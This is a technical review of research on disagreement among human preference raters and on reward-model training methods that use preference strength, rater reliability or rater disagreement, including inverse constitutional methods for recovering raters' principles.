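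Such differences between raters matter less when a developer subtracts one of a rater's scores from another, because a generally harsh rater lowers both. This may be one reason HelpSteer2, which relies on score differences, has a higher weighted kappa than MultiPref, which uses comparisons. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and raters, so they can't show which format works better. De Langis and colleagues cite one review that found comparisons more reliable than ratings and a 2025 study that found little difference.

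### Answers without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether a rater's answer expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. They draw on sixty years of survey research, including a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that many people gave largely unrelated answers when asked the same political question twice, months apart.

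Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish several things that a label can stand for:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to fill in the form. They recommend excluding such answers or giving them less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. It contains some information, but a different wording could change it.
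- A measurement artifact comes from the task itself, for example when a rater misunderstands the form.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes, and stays much the same over time and across equivalent wordings.

Raters may also disagree because they read the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each can be consistent, so having the same rater label a response again will not reveal the difference, though interviews or statistical comparisons between groups might. If raters disagree for this reason, the developer needs a clearer question rather than different responses for different users.

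Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers by searching two datasets for similar items that the same person had scored. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful a prompt is. The researchers used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding, then compared the embeddings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. They counted a person's scores for two similar items as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more.

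| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum similarity between prompts | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Similar pairs scored by one person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 | 16.3 |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. If 80% of the pairs differ by less than 15 points, the inconsistent pairs must differ by an average of nearly 60 points or more to bring the average over all pairs to 23.7. Yet the identical repeats among them differ by 35. The overall inconsistency rate of 19.9% is also far below the median rater's 56.4%. A few raters with many consistent pairs could cause that gap, but the PRISM rates still warrant caution.

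Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 44 involved exactly the same prompt, response and model. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These examples show that large reversals happen, but they don't give a test–retest rate. The 44 cases include only items whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so identical items that received steady scores are missing. The classification also counts a changed score for a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting gives little basis for a preference. The finding that all inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes therefore largely follows from the definition.

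### Similar prompts as a retest

PluriHarms has no identical repeats, so the test there depends on whether similar prompts mean the same thing. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the pairs to be equivalent and four to differ in harm. Someone who rated the more harmful prompt in one of those four pairs 20 points higher made a sensible distinction, but still counts toward the 35.7%.

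The three equivalent pairs are a better test. On these, 29.2% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. In the most extreme case, one person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise power output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Both requests are dangerous, but a reader who noticed "maximize reactor power output" and missed the end of the sentence might take the second for ordinary engineering, which would be a reading mistake rather than a preference formed on the spot.

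Embedding similarity is a weak guide to whether two texts mean the same thing. Qiu and colleagues found that its correlation with people's judgments of shared meaning was only 0.42. One of their pairs had a similarity of 0.85, well above the PluriHarms cut-off of 0.7, but the two responses gave incompatible definitions of a linear graph. The study used a different embedding model and compared responses instead of prompts, so its numbers don't apply directly to PluriHarms. Still, passing the cut-off doesn't guarantee that two prompts deserve the same rating, and the researchers had to read each pair to decide.

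A fairer retest would change only the wording of a prompt, or nothing at all. In a small additional survey with minimal changes in wording, Ghafouri and colleagues found that about 13% of raters scored equivalent content inconsistently. This suggests that wording affects some raters, but a smaller share than in the main figures.

A rater's scores can also change without changing which response the rater prefers. If a rater scores two responses 80 and 60 one day and 60 and 40 the next, both scores have fallen by 20 points, but the rater still prefers the same response. The PRISM and PluriHarms results are therefore more direct evidence about absolute ratings than about comparisons between two responses.

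Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affects the combined labels. PluriHarms raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that inconsistency makes verdicts more lenient instead of cancelling out.

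The limits of the rating scale may explain part of the link between consistency and high harm ratings. Someone who rates nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 can't produce a 15-point difference, so they will look consistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has more room to vary. If many people rated prompts near the top, filtering by consistency would favor strict raters even if they had thought no harder than the others.

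Removing any large group of raters will also flip some close votes, so the 18.6% would be more informative next to the share that flips when the same number of raters is removed at random. Still, a developer's choice of whom to exclude can change nearly one label in five. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. Background traits such as age, politics and personality explained little of the variation in inconsistency, so a developer couldn't use them to identify inconsistent raters in advance.

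### Disagreement among experts

Specialists can disagree even when they share a rubric. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used one to judge 360 mental health responses on eight factors. The intraclass correlation (ICC) ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. If these figures describe the reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings, the average of all three psychiatrists' ratings would have a reliability of only 0.23 to 0.56. The ICC can also be low because the responses are all about equally good, which leaves little real variation to detect.

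The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where safety limits are clearer, and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), where guidelines are less prescriptive. The study attributes this to different tolerance for clinical risk and different views on how directive a model should be. Each psychiatrist could explain their ratings with a coherent clinical philosophy. These explanations are better evidence of persistent disagreement than a coder's guess about why two strangers chose differently, although people can construct reasons after the fact. Retesting the psychiatrists would show whether each applies the same philosophy again.

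Graphic designers disagree even about questions that sound factual. Zhu and colleagues asked designers to judge pairs of images separately on nine criteria. Agreement between two designers ranged from about 55% for color harmony to 61% for whether an image contained the text the brief requested. The form had no tie option, so a designer had to pick one image even if both rendered the text correctly. Low agreement on such a criterion may therefore be due more to the forced choice than to differences in the designers' judgment.

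In *VERA-MH* (2026), clinicians did reach high agreement, with a chance-corrected reliability of 0.77, when they used its rubric to rate the safety of simulated conversations about suicide risk. Its developers narrowed the rubric's questions and arranged them in a fixed flow, which leaves less room for a clinician's own view of what matters.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), the validation study for this rubric, found that reliability varied between dimensions, and that the estimates for individual dimensions were less certain because the ratings were lopsided. The overall figure may therefore be higher because it pools different questions, as in the drug discovery study by Granqvist and colleagues. It also isn't directly comparable with the psychiatrists' ICC, which is a different statistic from a different task.

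A detailed rubric can also settle a clinical dispute before the ratings begin. If the rubric defines a directive reply as best practice, a clinician who prefers a gentler reply still has to give the gentler one a lower score.

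## Training experiments that put strength and disagreement back

When a dataset has several labels per comparison, or labels that record preference strength, researchers can train one model with the extra information and one without it. Most such experiments use MultiPref, HelpSteer2 or HelpSteer3, because few public datasets have several labels per comparison.

### Ordinary reward models on contested pairs

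Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary reward models' scores reflect disagreement among raters. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 either on one combined label per pair or on every rater's label separately, then used the trained models to score 500 held-out examples from each dataset. In agreed pairs, no rater rejected the majority's choice. In tied pairs, most raters called the responses equal. The researchers call contested pairs "diverging".

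| Training labels | Agreed pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, combined | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| MultiPref, all | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| HelpSteer2, combined | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| HelpSteer2, all | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The table gives the average win probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the response it scores higher, so every figure is at least 0.5. Training on all labels made the models less confident about ties, but also about pairs where raters agreed.

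Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models treat contested pairs much like agreed ones, even after training on all labels. Their figures for a regression model, which predicts each HelpSteer2 response's score from 1 to 5, are less clear-cut. With combined labels, the average gap between the two responses' scores was 1.57 on agreed pairs, 0.86 on tied pairs and 1.22 on contested pairs, about halfway between the other two. The gap rose to 1.34 on pairs where some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other, although a confident score is hardest to justify on those pairs.

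The researchers also tried to detect contested pairs by treating a small gap as a sign of conflict. They measured success with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen contested pair a higher conflict score than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The ordinary reward models got between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. One likely reason is that the gap can also be small when everyone considers the two responses equally good.

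### Rewards as distributions

Zhang and colleagues then built a model that predicts an average reward μ and a spread σ for each response. The difference between the rewards of A and B follows a normal distribution with

mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B,

where ρ is larger when more raters called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training brings the predicted shares of these answers close to the shares among the raters.

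The spread of the reward difference lets the model distinguish a tie from disagreement among raters. If responses A and B have the same average reward and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of raters will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% significant preferences, split evenly between the two responses.

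| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Average and spread, trained only on who won | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Average and spread, trained on ties and strength | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
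| Predicted distribution of 1–5 scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 0.16, which matches the difference on HelpSteer2 between the model in the last row and the best ordinary model. The last-row model flags a response as divisive if it is likely to get both 1s and 5s. The model trained only on which response won follows an earlier design by Siththaranjan and colleagues and is much less accurate. This suggests that recording ties and preference strengths helps a model learn about disagreement, although the two designs also differ in how they treat the correlation between responses.

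An AUROC of 0.65 is modest, since the detector would rank an uncontested pair above a contested one about a third of the time. Part of the improvement may also come from how the researchers interpreted the output. Nemotron, an ordinary model with 70 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.40 on MultiPref. Treating large gaps as the sign of conflict would raise this to 0.60, close to the new model's 0.615.

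A normal distribution has a single peak, so it represents two opposed groups of raters as one widely spread group. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows several peaks, and its model predicted multiple peaks more often for responses whose human ratings were more polarized. HelpSteer2's few ratings per response give only a rough picture of the true distribution.

### Losses that use stated strength

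If raters mark how much better the winner is, a developer can use this mark, m, in the loss in several ways. Meta introduced a margin with its Llama 2 models in 2023. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, proposed multiplying the loss by m instead, which has the same effect as repeating strong preferences in the data. Regression trains the reward model to make the score gap equal a stated amount. In the table, Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's. The third and fourth columns show the loss when Δ is 1. The last column shows the best-fitting gap for the five raters from the first example, if the data include all five labels and a slight preference counts as 1 and a strong one as 3.

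| Method | Loss | Slight preference (m = 1) | Strong preference (m = 3) | Best-fitting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | −log σ(Δ) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.41 for A |
| Margin | −log σ(Δ − m) | 0.69 | 2.13 | 0.40 for A |
| Weight | −m · log σ(Δ) | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.69 for B |
| Regression | (Δ − m)² | 0 | 4 | 0.60 for B |

Weighting and regression let the two strong preferences for B outweigh the three slight ones for A. The margin barely changes the result because one label can push the gap only so hard, however large the margin is, so A still wins with more votes. Regression is also the only one of the four methods that shrinks a gap when it is larger than the rater stated.

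Wang and colleagues compared the first three losses on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Before training, they averaged the three most similar labels for each task. For the five raters, those are the three slight preferences for A, so the stored label would be "A slightly better" and the two strong objections would disappear. They also dropped the 10% of tasks on which even the three most similar labels were more than two steps apart, and the 22% on which the average rounded to zero. Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Their experiment therefore tests the value of preference strength on pairs with little disagreement left.

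They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score the better of two responses higher. The ordinary and margin losses both reached 91.5, and the weighted loss reached 92.7. When the models started from one already trained on helpfulness scores, the ordinary loss reached 92.7, the margin loss 93.0 and the weighted loss 93.7. Weighting by strength improved accuracy over the ordinary loss by about one point in both cases. Regression on helpfulness scores alone reached 93.0.

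Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether the strength of raters' stated preferences predicts which response another rater will prefer. In HelpSteer3, they hid one rater's label and kept cases where the remaining raters agreed on the winner. The hidden rater chose the same winner 96.4% of the time when the others' average preference was slight, and 100% of the time when it was stronger. Data cleaning may explain the 100% figure. If HelpSteer3 keeps only labels within two steps of each other, as HelpSteer2-Preference does, two raters who both answered "better" can't appear alongside a third who preferred the other response.

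### Training on stated prices

To test the remedy their impossibility theorem suggests, Whitfill and Slocum asked raters what they would pay for the better response. Five raters gave prices for more than 25,000 pairs drawn from public Anthropic data and Chatbot Arena. Naming a price added an estimated 6–10% to the time per label. The prices were hypothetical, and the researchers put them on a common scale by dividing each rater's prices by that rater's standard deviation. One rater's scaled price was 6.34 for a list of data structures over a response that contained only a spreadsheet error, but 0.13 for a more formal explanation of the nuclear family.

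Their version of DPO uses the regression loss to train the gap between the two responses' implicit scores to equal the stated price. On held-out pairs, its squared error in predicting prices was 56% lower than that of ordinary DPO. The prices therefore contain information a model can learn, but the 56% figure may overstate how much. Ordinary DPO isn't trained on the price scale, so some of its error could come from using different units. Rescaling its gaps before the comparison would show how much of the error is due to units.

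In the small experiment with models that differed on three prompts, price-based training and ordinary DPO chose different models in 48 of 401 cases. In those cases, the person liked the price-based choice at least as well as the other 92% of the time, against 33% for the DPO choice. In a simulation, the researchers replaced raters with a reward model whose score differences served as perfect prices. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on these prices gave a 50% higher average reward than training on winners alone. Real raters can't supply such exact numbers, so the simulation is closer to a best case.

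Training on the real prices had smaller effects:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO with prices |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
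| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Consistent with the theory, prices hardly changed how often the model was right, but they shifted its successes from matters of style to pairs that raters cared about more. Arena-Hard uses a language model to compare answers to difficult user requests, here against GPT-4's answers. The price-trained model won about 55% more often than the baseline, but the difference was only 2.1 percentage points, and both lost to GPT-4 over 90% of the time.

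### Ranking comparisons by strength

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank for datasets that have only indirect signs of strength, such as how quickly a rater answered. People tend to choose faster when the difference is clear, but some are faster than others at everything, so a time of two seconds can mean different things. The method therefore uses only the order of the times within a group of similar comparisons:

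1. Put comparisons into groups in which the signal means roughly the same thing, such as all those by one rater.
2. Write each comparison as a winner and a loser.
3. Rank the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest, for example from the fastest answer to the slowest.
4. Add an artificial last item with a fixed score of 0.
5. Fit the reward model so that the gaps between winner and loser follow this order, using the Plackett–Luce formula.

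If two comparisons have gaps of 2 and 1, the formula gives the order "first, second, artificial item" a probability of 0.49. Swapping the gaps lowers it to 0.22, so training pushes the model to assign the larger gap to the comparison that was answered faster. The artificial item keeps each gap positive, so that the winner scores higher than the loser. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, so developers can mix in labels without a strength signal.

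In synthetic tests with simulated response times, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry's accuracy with 61–83% of the data. It did best when the response times had no noise. A competing method that tried to calculate gaps directly from response times did worse than Bradley–Terry because it didn't account for differences in speed between groups.

On real language data, the gains depended on which signal was used. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on 30 random splits of MultiPref and tested them on RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark. When they ranked comparisons by how far the four raters agreed, accuracy rose by 3.0 points over Bradley–Terry, and the model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match Bradley–Terry's accuracy. Real response times didn't help. Raters also gave reasons and other ratings on the MultiPref form, so the times may not reflect how long the choice itself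 took. Stated strength added only 0.6 points, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.41).

The 30% saving is in pairs, not labels, and each pair needs four labels to measure agreement. A developer with a fixed budget could instead collect one label each for up to four times as many pairs, but the experiment doesn't test that option. Using agreement as a sign of strength also assumes that a split vote means weak preferences. A pair that divides raters into two camps with strong, opposite views would rank at the bottom, next to pairs that nobody cares about.

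### Weighting by reliability or uncertainty

Several recent methods give less influence to labels that look unreliable. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization. It assumes that each comparison has a true answer (A, B or a tie) and that raters report it with errors. Starting from rough guesses of the true answers, the method estimates how often each rater gives each answer for each possible true answer. It uses these rates to update the probable true answers, then repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Dawid and Skene published this estimation procedure in 1979.

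The researchers drop every pair whose most probable answer is a tie, and multiply the DPO loss for the others by

weight = ½ × [tanh(1 − H) + 1],

where H is the entropy of the vote in bits, with more reliable raters counting for more. H is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. If all raters are equally reliable, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split has 0.51, so the contested pair keeps nearly 60% of the influence.

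Dropping pairs has a larger effect than the weights. The method classifies 29% of MultiPref pairs and 32% of HelpSteer2 pairs as ties, compared with 12% of each under simple voting. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. For models trained on MultiPref, this rate rose from 35.6% with ordinary DPO to 38.3% with the full method. It was 37.5% without the weights, and 35.8% with the weights but without the reliability estimates.

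HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as if it were one person. The method still raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 28.8% to 31.8%. The model had scored 30.3% before DPO, so part of that gain only reversed the drop caused by ordinary DPO. Since the method helped without rater identities, some of its benefit may come from removing close pairs rather than from finding unreliable people. Dropping the same number of close votes without estimating reliability would test this.

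Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate reliability during training. For each label, they calculate the probability that it is correct:

w = p·η / [p·η + (1 − p)(1 − η)],

where p is the current model's probability that the labeled winner is better, and η is the rater's estimated reliability. The loss trains the model toward the label with weight w and toward the opposite label with weight 1 − w. If p is 0.2 and η is 0.6, w is 0.27, so training mostly favors the response that the rater rejected. On MultiPref, the method raised the length-controlled win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 36.7% to 41.1%.

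Khorasani and colleagues adjust for uncertainty about the prompt instead of the rater. Their main loss is

−log σ[(β·Δ − τ·m) / q],

where Δ is now the difference between the two responses' log probability ratios, m is the stated strength, τ sets the size of the margin, and q is a scale between ½ and 2 that a small network predicts from the prompt. A larger q makes the loss less sensitive near the margin. In the best version, they also divide each log ratio by the length of the response.

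| Additions to DPO | Win rate against ordinary DPO, 800 prompts |
|---|---|
| Margin | 54.8% |
| Margin and prompt scale | 55.8% |
| Margin and length correction | 56.6% |
| Margin, prompt scale and length correction | 65.3% (62.0–68.6%) |

The prompt scale adds about 1 point without the length correction and about 9 points with it. These figures come from one training run of each version, so the interval covers variation between prompts but not between runs. Khorasani and colleagues warn that q isn't necessarily a measure of rater disagreement, because it also reflects errors in the models used to fit it. In their HelpSteer3 training data, 22,112 of 22,756 prompts have only one distinct pair of responses. They prove that one pair can't determine a prompt's scale, so the network has to pool information across prompts.

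### Whether down-weighting removes noise or minorities

Suppose 70% of raters always prefer short answers and 30% always prefer long ones. A method that assumes one true answer can score short answers as better and the minority as unreliable. With the formula in *RE-PO*, η for the minority could fall toward 0, and training would then use their labels as evidence for the response they rejected. Huang and colleagues' approach carries the same risk, because a rater who always gives the opposite answer is as informative as one who always agrees. They say their true answer is a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose one correct view, but the calculation treats it as correct.

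Cao and colleagues checked their reliability estimates by adding random errors to copies of a dataset, and the estimates closely followed the true error rates. This shows that the method can detect noise when all raters share one preference. The test included no group with a different preference, so it can't show whether the method would treat such a group's labels as noise.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) makes the same assumption in a method meant to serve minorities. It trains reward models for cultural groups, but gives less weight to a group's preference the more strongly a general reward model's scores contradict it, on the grounds that large disagreements are more likely to be errors. That could remove careless labels, but it also gives the least weight to the group's most distinctive views.

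*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, acknowledges that three raters per post are too few to separate real differences from noise. It suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that majority labels could also make reward models overconfident. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Prabhakaran and colleagues that found majority voting can under-represent some social groups.

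Repeat labels could help separate minority views from noise. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting labels by each rater's consistency, and note that excluding labels may discard valid information. But they also suggest giving less weight to items on which different raters disagree, which would again treat minority views as noise. None of the weighting methods described here used repeat labels.

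Contested pairs can also be useful for training. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The model trained on a range of agreement levels was the most accurate on 1,267 test comparisons, ahead of the one trained only on the highest-agreement pairs. The model trained only on the lowest-agreement pairs was clearly the worst. High-agreement pairs often differ in obvious ways, so a model trained without close pairs may not learn finer distinctions. Developers therefore have reason to be cautious about dropping contested pairs, even if the disagreement is mostly noise.

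### Baselines, outcome measures and scale

| Method | Extra information | Outcome | Ordinary training | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted loss (Wang and colleagues) | Stated strength | RewardBench | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| ResponseRank | Agreement among four raters | RewardBench 2 | – | 3.0 points higher |
| DPO with prices (Whitfill and Slocum) | Stated prices | Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| Reliability weighting (Huang and colleagues) | All labels, with rater IDs | AlpacaEval 2 | 35.6% | 38.3% |
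| *RE-PO* | Rater IDs | AlpacaEval 2 | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Margin, prompt scale and length correction (Khorasani and colleagues) | Stated strength | AlpacaEval | 16.4% | 21.6% |

The gains range from 1 to 5 points, but the rows can't be used to rank the methods. The studies in the last three rows all start from 8-billion-parameter Llama models, yet ordinary DPO scores 16% in one and about 36% in the other two, because the training data and judges differ. Khorasani and colleagues also say they didn't fully retune the methods they compared with theirs, which may favor their own.

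Most of these measures can't detect the loss of a minority view. RewardBench marks one response in each pair as correct, and AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model as the judge. When Zhang and colleagues ran the Arena-Hard judging prompt on MultiPref, the judge picked a winner on 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of those where raters agreed. A model that drops a minority's preferences could therefore score higher on such a benchmark. It would be better to ask raters from each camp how satisfied they are with the trained model.

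The experiments are also small by current standards. Wang and colleagues used their 70-billion-parameter reward model to train a chat model that scored 85.0 on Arena-Hard, but that score alone doesn't show how much the strength labels contributed. The other language models trained to write responses in these experiments have at most 8 billion parameters. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four datasets with rater disagreement to train reward models, which also have at most 8 billion parameters. Kaufmann and colleagues haven't yet used ResponseRank to train a language model to write responses. Huang and colleagues expect larger models to cope better with noise but not to resolve systematic conflicts between raters. It is also unknown how much strength labels would help a system that gets much of its training signal from AI feedback and automatic checks.

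## What outsiders have recovered from published preference data

Published preference data usually includes the prompts, responses and labels, but not the reasons for the raters' choices. Several outside research groups have tried to infer the standard behind the labels. Most have worked with hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset from 2022. Anthropic largely let its raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so there is no detailed rulebook to check the inferences against.

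### Measuring how much is left to raters

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "alignment discretion" for the latitude raters have in deciding which response is better. The idea comes from legal theory, in which judges have discretion when principles conflict or don't settle a case. Preference labeling usually lacks the kind of review that legal systems provide for judges' decisions.

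To measure discretion, the researchers needed a list of principles, and neither of the datasets they studied came with a complete one. They used 21 statements from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drew on public input, such as "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "protect free speech". For each pair of responses and each principle, GPT-4o judged which response followed the principle better, or that neither did. Every pair then falls into one of three classes:

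- Consensus: at least one principle favors one response, and no principle favors the other.
- Conflict: some principles favor one response and some favor the other.
- Indifference: no principle favors either response.

In one hh-rlhf conversation, a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. The first response asks whether the user understands how belief in God could be good for the friend. The second asks how the user wants to persuade the friend. GPT-4o judged the first more balanced and better at avoiding harm, and the second more helpful and more obedient. The rater chose the first, and so put balance and harm avoidance ahead of helpfulness and obedience in this case.

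Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary if it goes against a consensus. The arbitrariness rate is the share of such choices among consensus pairs. When two principles c and d conflict, they count how often the rater sides with c. They then give each principle a weight w, fitted so that

P(rater sides with c over d) = σ(w_c − w_d).

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with principles in place of responses. The weights rank the principles by priority. To compare two raters, the researchers calculate the discrepancy, which is the share of principle pairs that the two rank in opposite order. It is 0% for identical rankings, 100% for reversed ones and about 50% for unrelated ones.

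They applied these measures to 2,354 test pairs from the harmlessness part of hh-rlhf and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. Principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs. The table also includes reward models and language models as raters, with their discrepancy from the human labels.

| Who chose | Arbitrary choices, hh-rlhf | Arbitrary choices, PKU-SafeRLHF | Discrepancy, hh-rlhf | Discrepancy, PKU-SafeRLHF |
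|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward model based on Llama 3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model based on Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3 8B before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B before RLHF | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral 7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
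| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |

"Arbitrary" may be too strong a word for the human figures, because a rater who opposes a consensus may be following a principle that isn't on the list, such as a preference for short answers. Ordinary disagreement could also produce a rate like 28.9%. De Langis and colleagues found roughly 63% agreement on the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, and at that level 24–37% of single labels would differ from the more popular choice. Consensus pairs should be easier to judge than average, but nobody has checked this by having several raters label these particular pairs.

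As Buyl and colleagues point out, GPT-4o's rate of under 1% mostly shows self-consistency, because GPT-4o also supplied the judgments on each principle. The other raters' rates therefore measure disagreement with GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles, and might change with a different judge.

In the human labels of hh-rlhf, the highest priorities were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and protecting free speech were near the bottom, as expected for data collected to reduce harm. No principle took priority in every conflict. The three commercial models had priorities similar to one another's, mostly with democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top.

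This analysis treats all the human labels in a dataset as if they came from one rater. Two opposed groups of raters would therefore look like a single undecided rater, and the recovered order could describe a compromise that no rater holds.

The reward models came fairly close to the human priorities, but the language models trained on them didn't. The discrepancy was slightly larger after RLHF in all four tests, although each change was within the margin of error. Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to pass raters' priorities on to a language model. But their test is indirect, because they asked each language model to choose between two responses, while RLHF trains it to write them. Llama 3 chose against the consensus on hh-rlhf two times in three, which is worse than guessing and suggests that a model of this size struggles with the comparison task itself.

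### Working backwards from labels to principles

Instead of starting from a fixed list, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, derive the list from the labels. In ordinary constitutional AI, a model judges responses according to written principles, known as a constitution. The inverse method searches for a short constitution that would let a model reproduce labels that already exist:

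1. Propose. A language model sees a pair of responses and the label, and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite response.
2. Group. An algorithm converts the suggestions into embeddings and clusters those with similar meanings.
3. Sample. The method keeps one randomly chosen principle from each cluster.
4. Test. For each pair, a language model decides which response each principle favors, or that the principle is irrelevant. The researchers count how often these votes match the labels.
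5. Filter. They drop principles that don't help to reproduce the labels or that apply to less than 10% of pairs. They rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keep the top few.

A language model then relabels the data with the finished constitution in its prompt. The share of original labels it reproduces measures how well the constitution explains them.

This share needs a baseline, because a language model can reproduce many labels without a constitution. On AlpacaEval data, in which four people labeled each of 648 pairs, GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one. Its judgments already matched the raters' general preferences, so its high score with a constitution is no evidence that the constitution captured them.

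Reversing every label made the test harder because GPT-4o had to follow a standard opposed to its own. A constitution derived from 65 pairs raised its agreement with the reversed labels on 65 unseen pairs from 27% to 66%. With 324 pairs for deriving the constitution and another 324 for testing, agreement rose from 34% to 61%. The method can therefore recover information about an unfamiliar standard from a small sample, but it left more than a third of the labels unexplained.

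Findeis and colleagues also used the method to look for biases. They generated 400 candidate principles from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested them on a larger set of labels. If a principle's accuracy is below 50%, raters tended to choose against it.

| Principle: select the response that… | Chatbot Arena, accuracy | Chatbot Arena, pairs where it applies | PRISM, accuracy | PRISM, pairs where it applies |
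|---|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy | 57.1% | 97.1% | 57.7% | 96.9% |
| has a numbered list | 62.3% | 45.5% | 71.6% | 17.7% |
| takes a definitive stance without nuance | 57.1% | 11.4% | 49.1% | 31.2% |
| emphasizes neutrality over information | 40.8% | 10.2% | 58.0% | 46.2% |
| is overly general and vague | 26.8% | 9.6% | 26.1% | 23.1% |

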